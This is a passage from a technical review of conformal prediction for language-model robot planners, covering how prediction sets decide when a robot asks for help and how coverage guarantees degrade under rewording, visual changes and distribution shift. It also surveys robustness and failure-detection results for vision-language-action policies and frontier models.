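The researchers trained Gemma3-1B, a small Google model, on 4,000 missions in a simulated grid world, such as "put the yellow ball next to the red key". They used 400 missions for calibration during training and another 400 for evaluation. The model chose among six actions at each step. Before fine-tuning, every prediction set contained all six, so the robot asked for help at every step. The next table compares ordinary fine-tuning with *CoFineLLM*, which the researchers trained for a 95 per cent target and also tested at other targets.

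| Target coverage | Steps with help, ordinary | Steps with help, *CoFineLLM* | Missions with no question, ordinary | Missions with no question, *CoFineLLM* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 76.3% | 92.2% |
| 90% | 7.2% | 4.4% | 60.0% | 70.3% |
| 95% | 12.7% | 9.7% | 41.2% | 49.8% |
| 96% | 14.4% | 13.3% | 37.8% | 38.3% |

Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for most of the drop from 100 per cent. The extra penalty helps at the lower targets but makes very little difference at 96 per cent.

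Coverage was above the target throughout. At the 85 per cent target, *CoFineLLM* produced correct plans in 97 per cent of missions. If missions are exchangeable and no scores are tied, the average should be very close to 85 per cent. Ties could explain some of the surplus. The grid world may also contribute, because it often has several routes to the same goal and a robot can complete a mission without following the labelled route.

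Fine-tuning may be harder for real kitchens. Ren and colleagues tried to fine-tune OpenAI models for this kind of planning, as did Mullen and Manocha, and both groups found that the models overfitted, learning the training examples too closely to do well on others. People also have to write and label realistic household scenarios, whereas a program can generate thousands of grid worlds.

### A harder set of kitchen instructions

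KnowNo's kitchen tasks are short and involve only a few objects. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) is a more demanding text-only test with 1,000 pairs of kitchen instructions. Each pair contains a clear instruction and a version made ambiguous by changing a few words. For example, the clear version asks for coffee in a ceramic mug, and the ambiguous one asks only for a mug when the scene also contains a glass one. The scenes contain 23 objects on average, and the plans have about seven steps.

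A good planner should ask about only some of the ambiguous instructions in this test. In 42 per cent of the pairs, it should ask because the answer depends on the person's preferences. In the rest, it should use common sense or safety knowledge, for example to choose a microwave-safe plate.

Ivanova and colleagues calibrated KnowNo, LAP and a third conformal method, LofreeCP, on 100 examples with a target of 80 per cent, and tested them on 800. Their conclusion that the robot typically either always asked for help or never did fits only some of the results. KnowNo never asked with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and LofreeCP asked almost every time with Meta's Llama-2-7B, but KnowNo asked for help about half the time with the two Llama models. The more consistent failing was that the help rate hardly depended on whether the instruction was ambiguous. With Llama-3-8B, for example, KnowNo asked for help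 on about 52 per cent of the clear instructions and 50 per cent of those that depended on preferences.

A robot can have valid coverage and still ask for help at the wrong times. If it includes every option in every set, it always covers the correct one. If clear and ambiguous instructions are equally common, a robot that never asks can also reach 80 per cent coverage by correctly guessing all of the clear ones and 60 per cent of the ambiguous ones. The robot needs a good score to direct its questions to the instructions that require them.

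The more worrying AmbiK result is KnowNo's low intent coverage, which is Ivanova and colleagues' term for the share of expected keywords, such as "glass", that appear in the prediction set. With GPT-4, KnowNo scored 9 per cent on clear instructions and 2 per cent on those that depended on preferences. The random choice of calibration examples can't explain figures so far below 80 per cent, since coverage typically varies by only about four percentage points with 100 examples. However, intent coverage differs from the coverage in the guarantee. Keyword matching can penalise a correct action for its wording and give credit to one that is only partly correct.

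The results for two simpler methods also cast doubt on the metric. One had the model name its best action and say whether it was certain, and the other just had it name an action. The robot never asked for help with either method, so it always acted on a single answer. Yet with GPT-4 the first method scored 69 per cent on clear instructions and the second scored zero. It's hard to believe that GPT-4 never named a suitable action, so at least some of the difference probably comes from the prompts or the scoring.

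The calibration labels differ from the test labels too. If the person asks for "a mug", either mug counts as correct in calibration, but only the one the person had in mind counts as correct in the test. Suppose a model always gives the ceramic mug a confidence of 0.99. If calibration scores the most confident acceptable option, as KnowNo does, this counts as a correct answer with high confidence, and the cut-off rises towards 1. At test time the robot then picks the ceramic mug without asking, and it is wrong whenever the person wanted the glass one. The guarantee would apply to finding an acceptable mug, while the test measures whether the robot finds the intended one.

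A very high cut-off can also produce empty sets. Ivanova and colleagues list a calibration value of 1.00 for KnowNo with both GPT models. If this is the cut-off, as seems likely from the help rates, an option needs practically all of the model's confidence to pass, and often no option will. KnowNo's original rule is to ask for help when the set is empty, but AmbiK counts a request for help only when the set has more than one option. The set may therefore have been empty in some of the cases in which the robot "never asked".

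KnowNo did much better when Ivanova and colleagues ran it on its own 300 kitchen tasks. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, it succeeded in 79 per cent of tasks, just under the 80 per cent target, and asked for help in 80 per cent (85 per cent according to their appendix). They attribute the better result to simpler and more uniform tasks. Simplicity can explain why a planner asks for help less often, but the guarantee should hold for hard tasks too. The scoring probably matters more, because this experiment followed KnowNo's original procedure, which uses the same definition of a correct option in calibration and testing.

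On the same 300 tasks, LAP succeeded only 17 per cent of the time and LofreeCP 14 per cent. These results point to a mismatch between calibration and testing rather than a weak score, since even random scores would reach about 80 per cent after proper calibration. We can therefore infer little from them about either method's potential. AmbiK is good evidence that language models struggle to tell ambiguous instructions from clear ones, but much weaker evidence about whether conformal coverage holds.

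### When the model hides its probabilities

Designers who can't see a model's token probabilities can ask it the same question repeatedly and count the answers. Su and colleagues introduced LofreeCP, which builds its scores this way, for question answering in 2024. It combines the frequency of each answer with a measure of how varied the answers are and how similar they are in meaning. Ivanova and colleagues were the first to apply LofreeCP to robot planning, and they fixed its two adjustable weights at 0.1 for every model.

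A planner with lettered options can easily estimate its confidence in each option by counting how often the model picks that letter, but the model may never pick the correct one. When Ren and colleagues varied the examples in the prompt and queried the model 20 times, the correct option received no votes in some scenarios, so its estimated confidence was zero. If this happens in more than about 15 per cent of calibration cases, a conformal threshold for 85 per cent coverage has to include options with no votes. Every option then passes, so the robot always asks for help.

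*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, by Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, addresses this problem for open-ended answers by adding an option called "everything else", which stands for all the answers the model hasn't given yet. The paper estimates this option's probability by dividing the number of answers that have appeared exactly once by the number of queries. If ten queries about the bowl produce "plastic bowl" seven times, "metal bowl" twice and "use the oven" once, the estimated probability that the right answer is still missing is 1/10.

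The method also estimates how much another query would help. If t is the number of queries and N₂ is the number of answers that have appeared exactly twice, the expected fall in the missing probability is 2N₂/t². In the example this is 2/100, or two percentage points. The software stops querying when the expected fall is below a limit, which it sets in advance to keep the average number of queries within a budget. Hard questions therefore get more queries than easy ones.

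After the queries, the method scores each answer the model has given as 1 minus its estimated probability, and scores "everything else" as 2 minus the missing probability. These answers therefore always enter the prediction set before "everything else". On a set of school arithmetic problems with a 95 per cent target, Noorani and colleagues achieved 95 per cent coverage and needed "everything else" in 16 per cent of sets. Two earlier methods with the same average number of queries needed it in 61 and 70 per cent.

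These were text problems with no robot involved. For a planner, "everything else" would work much like KnowNo's "an option not listed here", and the robot would have to ask an open question. Repeated queries also take time, which matters more when a person is waiting for the robot.

Access to token probabilities still affects which models researchers test. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* used Gemini 3 Flash to describe the predicted outcomes but the older Gemini 2.0 Flash to choose among them, because the older model's interface provides these probabilities. The paper's main comparison nevertheless used probabilities that the model stated in words, and these were good enough to reach the coverage target with the structured prompt about possible meanings.

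Newer models do not reliably ask for clarification on their own. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested three OpenAI models, without conformal calibration, on instructions to place a piece. With a text description of the scene, GPT-4.1 asked a clarifying question in 1.6 per cent of turns, the newer GPT-5 in 23.8 per cent, and GPT-5.5, the newest, in 8.8 per cent. When working from images, all three asked more often when their stated beliefs were spread over more possibilities, but the researchers judged this signal too weak to determine reliably when to ask. A conformal threshold on the same beliefs could guarantee coverage, but the robot would probably still ask many unnecessary questions because the signal is weak.

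## Why can a changed input break the guarantee?

KnowNo met its targets in trials where the calibration and test scenes came from the same source. The proof of coverage assumes that the new case's score is equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores. A changed input can break this assumption only if it changes how the scores are distributed, which many input changes don't do.

A perturbation changes the words or images the robot receives without changing the correct action. A distribution shift is any difference between the distributions of calibration and deployment cases. A perturbation does not always cause a shift, and a shift can happen without a perturbation, for example when a household starts giving the robot harder jobs.

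### Four kinds of change

In KnowNo's simulated tabletop experiments, Ren and colleagues used a program to replace "bowl" with words such as "container", "round object" and "receptacle", and "blue" with "cyan" or "navy", in both calibration and test instructions. The word "receptacle" may well lower the model's confidence in the right option, but it does the same in the calibration cases, so the threshold already allows for the drop. A person who says "receptacle" instead of "bowl" has therefore perturbed the input without shifting the distribution. "Basin" is not on the program's list, so the calibration scores don't measure its effect.

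When inputs vary in familiar ways, the guarantee still holds, but only on average. Overall coverage of 85 per cent could mean 60 per cent on the one instruction in ten that says "receptacle" and about 88 per cent on the rest.

If the robot moves to a household that uses "receptacle" in half of its instructions, coverage falls to about 74 per cent because the mix of instructions has changed, even though every word is in the calibration data. New phrasings or scenes that appear at random have a similar effect, and the drop in coverage depends on how common they are and how badly the planner handles them.

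A persistent shift affects every case from some point on, so no unaffected cases after that point offset the loss of coverage. *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (Huang, Sharma et al., 2023) gives the change from night to day and sensor wear as examples, and compares a robot's data to a time series. Updating the language model can have the same effect even if the inputs stay the same, because the old threshold is then applied to the updated model's scores.

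The robot itself may cause the shift. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) studies predictors that alter their own data once in use, such as a lending rule that affects who later defaults. A household robot could plausibly do this too. People tired of being asked which bowl they mean may start saying "the plastic one". This would probably raise coverage, but the old calibration cases would no longer be representative.

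An adversary who picks the worst change for each input can break the guarantee without using new words. Suppose every instruction has ten paraphrases, all common in the calibration data, and the prediction set misses the right action for 15 per cent of paraphrases, independently of one another. Coverage is then 85 per cent for a random paraphrase. Against an adversary who can try all ten, it falls to 0.85¹⁰, or about 20 per cent, because the prediction set must contain the right action for all ten. In practice the misses would cluster on hard instructions, so coverage against the adversary would be somewhere between 20 and 85 per cent.

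Huang and colleagues describe an even harsher setting, in which the data may be any sequence, including one chosen by an opponent who knows the robot's future plans. Methods for this setting control the long-run error rate instead of providing a guarantee for each step.

### How far coverage can fall

As before, let F be the distribution function of the calibration scores, so that F(q̂) is the coverage of the threshold q̂. Let G be the same function for deployment cases. The robot keeps its threshold, so the loss of coverage is

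F(q̂) − G(q̂).

Only the difference at the threshold matters. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) defines the coverage gap the same way.

Nobody knows G before deployment, but a bound on the loss follows from the total variation distance, d, between the old and new score distributions. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. "The score is at most q̂" is one such event, so G(q̂) is at least F(q̂) − d. The inequality holds for every calibration set. Averaging over calibration sets, and using the fact that F(q̂) is at least 1 − ε on average, gives

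P(y′ is in C(x′)) ≥ 1 − ε − d.

Mahrous and Di Pietro use this argument to prove the bound for split conformal prediction. The same subtraction works for KnowNo's stricter guarantee about a single calibration set, because the inequality holds before any averaging.

*C-GRPO* (2026), which applies conformal prediction to the training of language models, derives its bound by pairing deployment cases with calibration-type cases so that the two members of a pair differ with probability d. If a fault alters 20 per cent of the inputs, d is therefore at most 0.20, and a guarantee of 85 per cent falls to 65 per cent at worst.

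The actual loss is often much smaller. If coverage is still 85 per cent on the unaltered inputs and is 50 per cent on the altered ones, overall coverage is

0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.78.

Coverage falls by seven percentage points because 20 per cent of inputs are altered and coverage on those inputs drops by 35 points. If the fault struck at random and the planner covered none of the altered inputs, overall coverage would still be 68 per cent. To lower it to 65 per cent, an adversary would have to alter only inputs that the planner would otherwise have covered, and cause a miss on every one.

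The bound is as good as it can be for someone who knows nothing but d. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, show this as a special case of a more general result. They allow every score to move by up to s, and a share ρ of the cases to change arbitrarily. The worst possible coverage is then

F(q̂ − s) − ρ.

This formula is useful when a perturbation changes every input slightly, as a dimmer lamp might. Even if every score moves only a little, the total variation distance d can be as large as 1, which makes the bound 1 − ε − d useless. But a small movement matters only for scores just below the threshold. With q̂ = 0.72 and s = 0.05, only cases with scores between 0.67 and 0.72 are at risk. If they make up 5 per cent of all cases, coverage falls from 85 to 80 per cent at worst, or to 78 per cent if another 2 per cent of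 cases can change arbitrarily.

Aolaritei and colleagues assume that the score varies smoothly with the input, so that small changes in the input produce small changes in the score. This assumption seems more reasonable for a slightly darker image than for an instruction, where replacing one word may change the confidence a lot.

Distances between the raw inputs can greatly overstate a shift's effect on coverage. Suppose every instruction uses a wording that never occurs in the calibration data. The total variation distance between the old and new texts is then 1, but if the model gives the right option the same confidence as before, the distance between the scores is zero and coverage doesn't change. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) works directly with the scores because any shift affects coverage only through them.

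A shift can also raise coverage. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) reports a simulation in which the quantity to be predicted became noisier as an input x rose from 0 to 1. Calibration used values of x spread evenly over that range, but the test cases mostly had lower values. Coverage rose from the target of 90 per cent to 94.6 per cent, and the intervals were about 18 per cent wider than fresh calibration would have given. Similarly, a robot that moves to a household with clearer instructions would succeed more often than promised but ask more questions than it needs to.

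In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) write that conformal guarantees for motion planning "collapse" once a distribution shift occurs. The promised coverage level is no longer guaranteed, but actual coverage may hardly change, and an owner who knew d would still have a guarantee, though a weaker one. Owners don't know d, however, and Correia and Louizos call it impractical to estimate without the probability densities of both distributions.

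Unlabelled deployment cases give some information, because the robot has a confidence for every option even when the right one is unknown. Correia and Louizos use the lowest and highest scores in each case to bound the unknown score distribution. If a planner's options always include the right one, an empty prediction set must be a miss and a set with all five options must be a success. With a cut-off of 0.28, though, no set can hold all five, so unlabelled cases can reveal some misses but can't confirm adequate coverage.

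### When the calibration cases differ among themselves

The bound above assumes that all the calibration cases come from one distribution, which may not be true if an owner collects them over several months. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) gives a bound that makes no assumption about how the cases are distributed or how they depend on each other.

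Their argument swaps the new case with one calibration case at a time. Let R be the list of all N + 1 scores in order, and let Rⁱ be the list after case i and the new case trade places. For ordinary conformal prediction, which gives all calibration cases equal weight, coverage falls below 1 − ε by at most

[ d(R, R¹) + d(R, R²) + … + d(R, Rᴺ) ] / (N + 1),

where d(R, Rⁱ) is the total variation distance between the distributions of the two lists. If the cases are exchangeable, a swap makes no difference to the distribution, every term is zero, and the original guarantee returns.

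This bound is weaker than the simple one when there is a single shift between the calibration cases and the new case. Barber and colleagues show that if the cases are independent, each term is at most 2dᵢ − dᵢ², where dᵢ is the distance between the distributions of case i and the new case. This limit is roughly twice the distance because a swap changes two places in the list. With 400 calibration cases and a distance of 0.20, the loss could be almost 36 percentage points under the swap bound, compared with 20 under the simple bound.

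The bound from Barber and colleagues has an advantage when only some of the calibration cases are out of date. Suppose an owner collects 100 cases, rearranges the kitchen, and then collects another 300 independently. The 300 recent cases add nothing to the sum in the bound, and each old case adds at most 1. The loss of coverage is therefore at most 100/401, or about 25 percentage points, however different the old kitchen was. Barber and colleagues also allow unequal weights, so an owner can rely more on the recent cases.

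The bound can be small even when the data as a whole are far from exchangeable. In one example, the probability that a label is 1 alternates between slightly above and slightly below one half. If the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, coverage falls by at most four percentage points. But in a long enough sequence, a statistician could almost always detect the alternation, so the whole sequence is nearly as far as possible from any exchangeable one.

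Corrupted calibration cases do less harm than corrupted deployment cases. Barber and colleagues show that the miss rate is at most ε/(1 − 0.20) when the cases are independent, deployment is clean, and each calibration case has a 20 per cent chance of being corrupted in an arbitrary way. For ε = 0.15, this bound is 18.75 per cent, so coverage is at least 81.25 per cent. The same rate of corruption in deployment could lower coverage to 65 per cent.

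Their experiment on Australian electricity data shows that the order of the cases can affect coverage even when the cases are the same. With a target of 90 per cent, ordinary conformal prediction covered 85.2 per cent of the transfers between two states when the data were in their original order. After a random shuffle, which makes the data exchangeable, it covered 89.9 per cent.

None of this helps if the new case comes from a distribution completely unlike that of the calibration data. Barber and colleagues state that no method can then guarantee coverage without further assumptions.

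### What the robot does after a perturbation

Losing coverage can lead to quite different behaviour. Suppose a person wants the plastic bowl in the microwave, and the confidence cut-off is still 0.28. The table gives invented confidences for the original instruction and for three possible effects of a perturbation.

| Input | Plastic bowl (right) | Metal bowl | Other three options, total | Options that pass | What happens |
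|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 | plastic bowl | the robot acts correctly |
| Confidence moves to a wrong option | 0.22 | 0.74 | 0.04 | metal bowl | the robot makes a mistake without asking |
| Confidence spreads evenly | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | none | the person halts the robot |
| Confidence splits between the bowls | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | both bowls | the robot asks and the person chooses |

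Only the wrong singleton leads the robot to put metal in the microwave. The empty set counts as an equally bad coverage failure, although it does little more than briefly annoy the person. Its nonconformity score is even slightly worse, at 0.80 compared with 0.78. The even split between the bowls doesn't reduce coverage, but it raises the help rate.

The owner therefore can't predict how many more wrong actions the robot will take just from a fall in coverage from 85 to 78 per cent. The robot will tend to halt on the extra misses if the perturbation mostly makes the model less certain, but if it makes the model confidently wrong, the prediction set will contain only a wrong action and the robot will take it.

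The change in confidence can be tiny. Suppose the model gives 0.61 to a wrong option and 0.30 to the right one, and the robot asks for help because both are in the prediction set. If a rewording lowers the right option's confidence by 0.03, to just below the threshold, only the wrong option remains and the robot acts on it without asking. The owner sees only that the robot asked one fewer question, so a falling help rate could look like an improvement. Experiments are needed to determine how often rewording and visual changes disturb current models this much.

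### Errors that enter before the scoring

In the table, the perturbation changes only the confidences, but a perturbation can also affect earlier stages. KnowNo's language model reads a description of the scene and proposes four steps before it scores the options.

If glare causes the object detector to swap the labels of the two bowls, the prompt still looks normal. The model gives a confidence of 0.93 to putting the "plastic" bowl in the microwave, and the robot picks up the metal one. The correct option was to microwave the bowl labeled "metal", which is really the plastic one. That option has a confidence of 0.04 and a score of 0.96, well above the threshold of 0.72. At best, the threshold allows for the detector's usual rate of such mistakes, not for a higher rate caused by the summer sun.

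KnowNo's microwave trials provide little evidence about this problem because Ren and colleagues scripted the robot's movements and assumed that the object locations were known, as they did for some of the other harder kitchen tasks.

A rewording can also remove the right action from the list of candidates. If the person says "warm my soup in the safe one", the model might propose four steps, none of which puts the plastic bowl in the microwave. The correct answer is then "an option not listed here", but if the candidates are plausible, the model may give this option a confidence of only 0.05. If one of the candidates gets 0.80, the prediction set contains only that wrong action.

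The calibration data include cases where the right action is missing from the list at their usual rate, so the danger is that these cases become more common. Suppose coverage is 86 per cent when the right action is on the list and 30 per cent when it is missing. If it is missing in 2 per cent of cases, overall coverage is about 85 per cent. If new phrasings raise that share to 12 per cent, coverage falls to about 79 per cent, even though the model scores each kind of list as well as before.

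### How one error affects later steps

A perturbation is more likely to affect a task that has more steps. KnowNo scores a whole task by its worst step, so one badly perturbed step is enough to make the task a miss. If a fault has an independent 4 per cent chance of altering each step, it affects about 18 per cent of five-step tasks and 34 per cent of ten-step tasks. When the guarantee covers whole tasks, d is the share of affected tasks. The same calculation applies to *CoFineLLM*, which also scores a mission by its worst step and assumes independent missions from one distribution.

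Some faults last for the whole task. A detector that mislabels a bowl at the first step will probably mislabel it at the next, because the bowl and the lighting are the same. For a given rate of altered steps, clustered faults affect fewer tasks than scattered ones. But the robot is also less likely to notice its mistake, because each new description of the scene repeats it.

A wrong action also takes the robot outside its calibration data, which contain no scene with the metal bowl already in the microwave by mistake. If the next prompt mentions only that the bowl is inside and the door is closed, the model may assign 0.95 confidence to starting the microwave. The robot would then start it without asking, and the person would lose the chance to notice the mistake.

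## How much do rewording and visual change disturb current robot models?

When an instruction is reworded or the camera images are degraded, some current robot models complete almost as many tasks as before, while others complete less than half as many. Most studies of these changes count completed tasks, and a few also measure the model's uncertainty. They don't measure coverage, so they can't establish whether a conformal guarantee would still hold. They do show how performance and confidence change, which is relevant because the guarantee depends on confidence.

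Some of the studies test planners, while others test vision-language-action models, which map camera images and an instruction directly to movements and have no list of options to score. A result for one kind of system may not hold for the other.

### Direct control policies and reworded instructions

The largest losses from rewording appear in direct control policies. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested OpenVLA, an open model with seven billion parameters, on the simulated LIBERO tasks. Developers fine-tune OpenVLA on one fixed sentence for each task, and the standard test reuses those sentences. When Li and colleagues replaced them with paraphrases, success fell from 85.6 to 47.6 per cent on ten tasks that involve moving a particular black bowl to a plate. The comparison used 250 runs from matched starting positions.

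A language model wrote the paraphrases. One of the researchers checked 240 of them and judged that 78 changed the task. The loss was still 35.7 points with only the acceptable paraphrases. The kind of rewording mattered more. The loss was 14.8 points for swapping individual words, 28.8 for typing errors and odd capitals, and 48 for restructuring the sentence.

Two stronger policies, OpenVLA-OFT (a later version of OpenVLA) and π0.5 (from Physical Intelligence), had measurable losses in only one of the four groups of tasks. In that group, OpenVLA-OFT lost 10.4 points and π0.5 lost 7.2, compared with 36.8 for OpenVLA. All ten tasks in the group share a scene, so the robot can identify the task only from the instruction.

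In the other groups, a policy can seem robust because it barely uses the instruction. Li and colleagues checked this by giving each policy the instruction for a different task. When the instruction named the wrong object, OpenVLA-OFT still fetched the right one 96 per cent of the time, because the scene alone was enough to identify the task.

Training on varied wording removed OpenVLA's performance loss on reworded instructions. Li and colleagues gave one copy of the model extra training on 210 phrasings of the ten bowl tasks and another copy the same amount of extra training on the original sentences.

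| Version of OpenVLA | Original wording | Paraphrases | Phrasings kept out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 85.6% | 47.6% | 57.6% |
| Extra training, original wording | 82.8% | 50.8% | 56.4% |
| Extra training, varied wording | 81.6% | 83.6% | 83.6% |

The retrained policy still used the instruction, since it succeeded in only 2.8 per cent of runs when given the wrong one. The retraining took about an hour. It did not include typing errors, which still lowered the policy's success rate by 6.8 points. Language models generated all the phrasings, so the retraining has not been tested on sentences written by people.

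Other policies show smaller losses. Raghavan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Continual Imitation Learning Remain Grounded?*, trained policies on LIBERO tasks one after another, using eight methods. Paraphrases lowered average success by 1.6 to 8 percentage points. The policy with the smallest loss succeeded only 7 per cent of the time with the original wording, so its success rate had little room to fall. The best policy's success rate fell from 78 to 70 per cent.

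Even π0.5 can be sensitive to wording outside LIBERO. In a small test on one task, *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) found that the model did worse with paraphrases and with instructions that gave too little or too much detail. When the instruction was "Put the apple away", the arm moved at random without aiming for the apple. A planner like KnowNo should ask where the apple goes, but a direct control policy has no built-in way to ask.

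Many failures after rewording may come from movements that are slightly off, rather than from the policy mistaking one task for another. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compared the movements that three policies predicted from a paraphrase with those they predicted from the standard instruction for each task in the same scene. All three policies predicted movements closer to those for the intended task than to those for a different one. The same rewording might not make a planner fail, because a small change in its confidences wouldn't necessarily change which options pass the threshold.

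### Frontier models under five kinds of change

RoboColiseum is a simulated benchmark that tests the effects of both wording and images. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (Huang, Wang et al., 2026) used it to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Each model did more than a planner but less than a direct control policy. It looked at the images, decided what to do next and chose where the arm should go. Separate software checked that the arm could reach the target and worked out the joint movements.

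In most tasks, the robot had to pick up an object identified by its colour, number, size or some other property. Huang and colleagues then varied one thing at a time while keeping the task the same. Scores run from 0 to 1 and give partial credit for completed sub-steps, so they aren't success rates.

| Condition | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
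| No change | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Instruction phrasing | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Background and lighting | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Camera position | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Robot's starting pose | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Image quality | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Poor image quality, including missing frames, a partly blocked lens and image noise, did the most harm to all four models. For Opus 5.5, moving the camera was almost as harmful. Sol and Opus 5.5 had nearly the same score on unchanged inputs, but with degraded images Sol scored 0.18 and Opus 5.5 scored 0.76.

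Rewording lowered scores by 0.09 to 0.18, much less than it lowered OpenVLA's. It's hard to tell how much of this drop came from misunderstanding the instructions, because a different starting pose lowered scores by 0.06 to 0.20 without changing the words or the correct object. The scores also combine the choice of action with the quality of the movement, while a planner's coverage concerns only the choice. Huang and colleagues ran each case only once, and they used a lower reasoning setting for Argon than for the other models because its responses were too slow at the higher one.

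Poorer information can also make a task longer. In a separate comparison on ten tasks, GPT-6 Astra completed nine with its usual summaries of how far each movement had missed its target, and eight without them. But removing the summaries raised the average number of planning decisions from 16.7 to 35.6. For a planner like KnowNo, more decisions mean more chances to leave the correct option out of a prediction set.

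### Planners and the plans they write

There is less evidence about how planners respond when a user rewords a request. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) tests language-model agents on 29 types of paraphrase. It notes that earlier studies mostly varied the system around the agent, such as its prompt template, rather than the user's words.

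Restricting a planner's choices may make it less sensitive to rewording. *MobiAgent* (2026) tested two planners built on GPT-5.4 on four household tasks, each phrased three ways, and counted the steps in their plans. MobiAgent's own planner picks every step from a fixed catalogue of skills. According to the paper, rewording changes the vocabulary within a step but not the number of steps. KnowNo's language model writes its candidate steps freely, so it lacks this protection.

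In *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution*, Kim, Trevithick and colleagues (2026) tested a direct control policy that receives instructions from a planner. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the steps for a simulated kitchen task, and a smaller local policy carried them out. Fable 5 then reworded the steps. For example, "Open up the cabinet" became "Grasp the cabinet door handles and swing the doors open."

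Across four versions of the local policy, the rewording lowered success by at most 4.6 percentage points. The loss was at most 0.9 points for a policy trained on several styles of description, and at most 1.7 points for one whose training also described the tasks at several levels of detail. Changing the planner had a larger effect in one comparison, where the basic policy succeeded in 39.2 per cent of tasks with Fable 5's plans and 32.5 per cent with Gemini's, perhaps because the plans differed in content as well as wording. Each success rate comes from 240 runs with one random seed, so differences of a few points could be partly due to chance. The rewording also sometimes added helpful detail, as in the cabinet example. Because the planners always saw the same request, the experiment didn't test whether they would write a worse plan for a user who phrased it differently.

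Faults elsewhere in the robot can look like planning errors. In *Alpha* (2026), Joy compared a planner based on Meta's Llama 3 with a scripted planner that always had the blocks' positions. Each planner completed 75 simulated runs of one task, moving a red block to a target area. The runs used matching starting positions and faults, including delayed sensor readings, a slipping grip and targets beyond the arm's reach.

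Excluding the runs with corrupted planner output, both planners succeeded in the same 33 of 60 runs (55 per cent). However, the sensor fault misplaced the block by only 2.5 centimetres, which the gripper could tolerate, so this result doesn't show that a language model copes well with a badly wrong description of the scene.

When Joy corrupted the planner's output, the language-model planner failed in all 15 runs and the scripted planner succeeded in all 15. The comparison is uneven because the fault never reached the scripted planner, which doesn't write its plan as text. All five runs at the weakest setting failed, even though that setting was supposed to corrupt a plan only about 46 per cent of the time. The failures were harmless because a format check caught the damaged plans and stopped the robot before it moved, but the check wouldn't catch a well-formed plan to pick up the wrong block.

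### Does uncertainty rise before a failure?

A confidence threshold can catch a mistake only if confidence falls along with performance. The studies by Huang, Kim and Joy didn't measure confidence, so the evidence here comes from direct control policies. Engineers use these policies' uncertainty scores in failure monitors, and some of the monitors have conformal thresholds.

Researchers often judge uncertainty scores by their AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher score than a randomly chosen success. The AUROC is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one.

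Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, made four copies of π0.5 with small random changes to their weights. They measured how much the copies and the original differed in the movements they proposed, while the robot followed only the original. The idea is that the copies should agree in situations that the training data covered well. Over 6,000 simulated runs with moved objects, altered objects or different surroundings, the average AUROC for detecting failures was 0.866. A simpler method, which samples several movements from the unchanged policy, averaged 0.814.

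Results were much worse than the averages in one group of tasks when objects moved. π0.5 succeeded only 21 per cent of the time. The AUROC for detecting failures was 0.640 with the altered copies and 0.484 with simple sampling, so the sampled movements varied no more in failed runs than in successful ones.

Run length may also partly explain the high averages. A successful run ends as soon as the task is complete, but a failed run continues to the time limit. Lee and Har use the highest score in each run, and a longer run has more chances to produce a high one. In similar tests with OpenVLA-OFT, Li and colleagues found that the number of planning steps alone perfectly separated failures from successes. Disagreement between paraphrases had an AUROC of 0.836 over whole runs but only 0.480 over the first five steps.

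That test had only 14 failures, so Li and colleagues repeated it in scenes with an extra mug, where 51 of 500 runs failed. Over the first five steps, paraphrase disagreement reached 0.60, while methods that altered the image or the model's internal activity stayed close to 0.5. Catching 80 per cent of the failures with the paraphrase score would have raised false alarms in 67.5 per cent of successful runs. Two of the other signals reached 0.70 to 0.79 from about step 12, when a typical successful run was almost over.

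A model's internal activity may predict failure better than its movements do. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) covered part of OpenVLA's camera image with a black rectangle, which cut its success rate from 57 to 17 per cent. They then tried to distinguish about the last 15 steps before a failure from earlier steps in the failed runs. Disagreement between movements predicted from slightly altered images had an AUROC of 0.496, while a simple classifier using the model's internal activity reached 0.972.

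However, the classifier had been fitted to runs of the same tasks from the same starting positions. When Mahato and Ren shifted the camera image instead of covering part of it, the classifier's AUROC fell to 0.689. On normal images, it gave an average of 3.3 warnings per run, even with a threshold chosen on those same runs. The policy failed 43 times with normal images but never in 100 runs with changed colours. The colour change seems unlikely to have prevented every failure, so the failure records may need checking.

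### Which failures stay confident?

A policy can be confidently wrong when a changed input pushes all its predictions in the same direction. Suppose K movements sampled for one instruction each equal the correct movement plus a constant error b and a random error with variance σ². The expected squared error of their average is

‖b‖² + σ²/K.

Disagreement between the samples reveals only σ². If b is large and σ² is small, the samples agree on a wrong movement.

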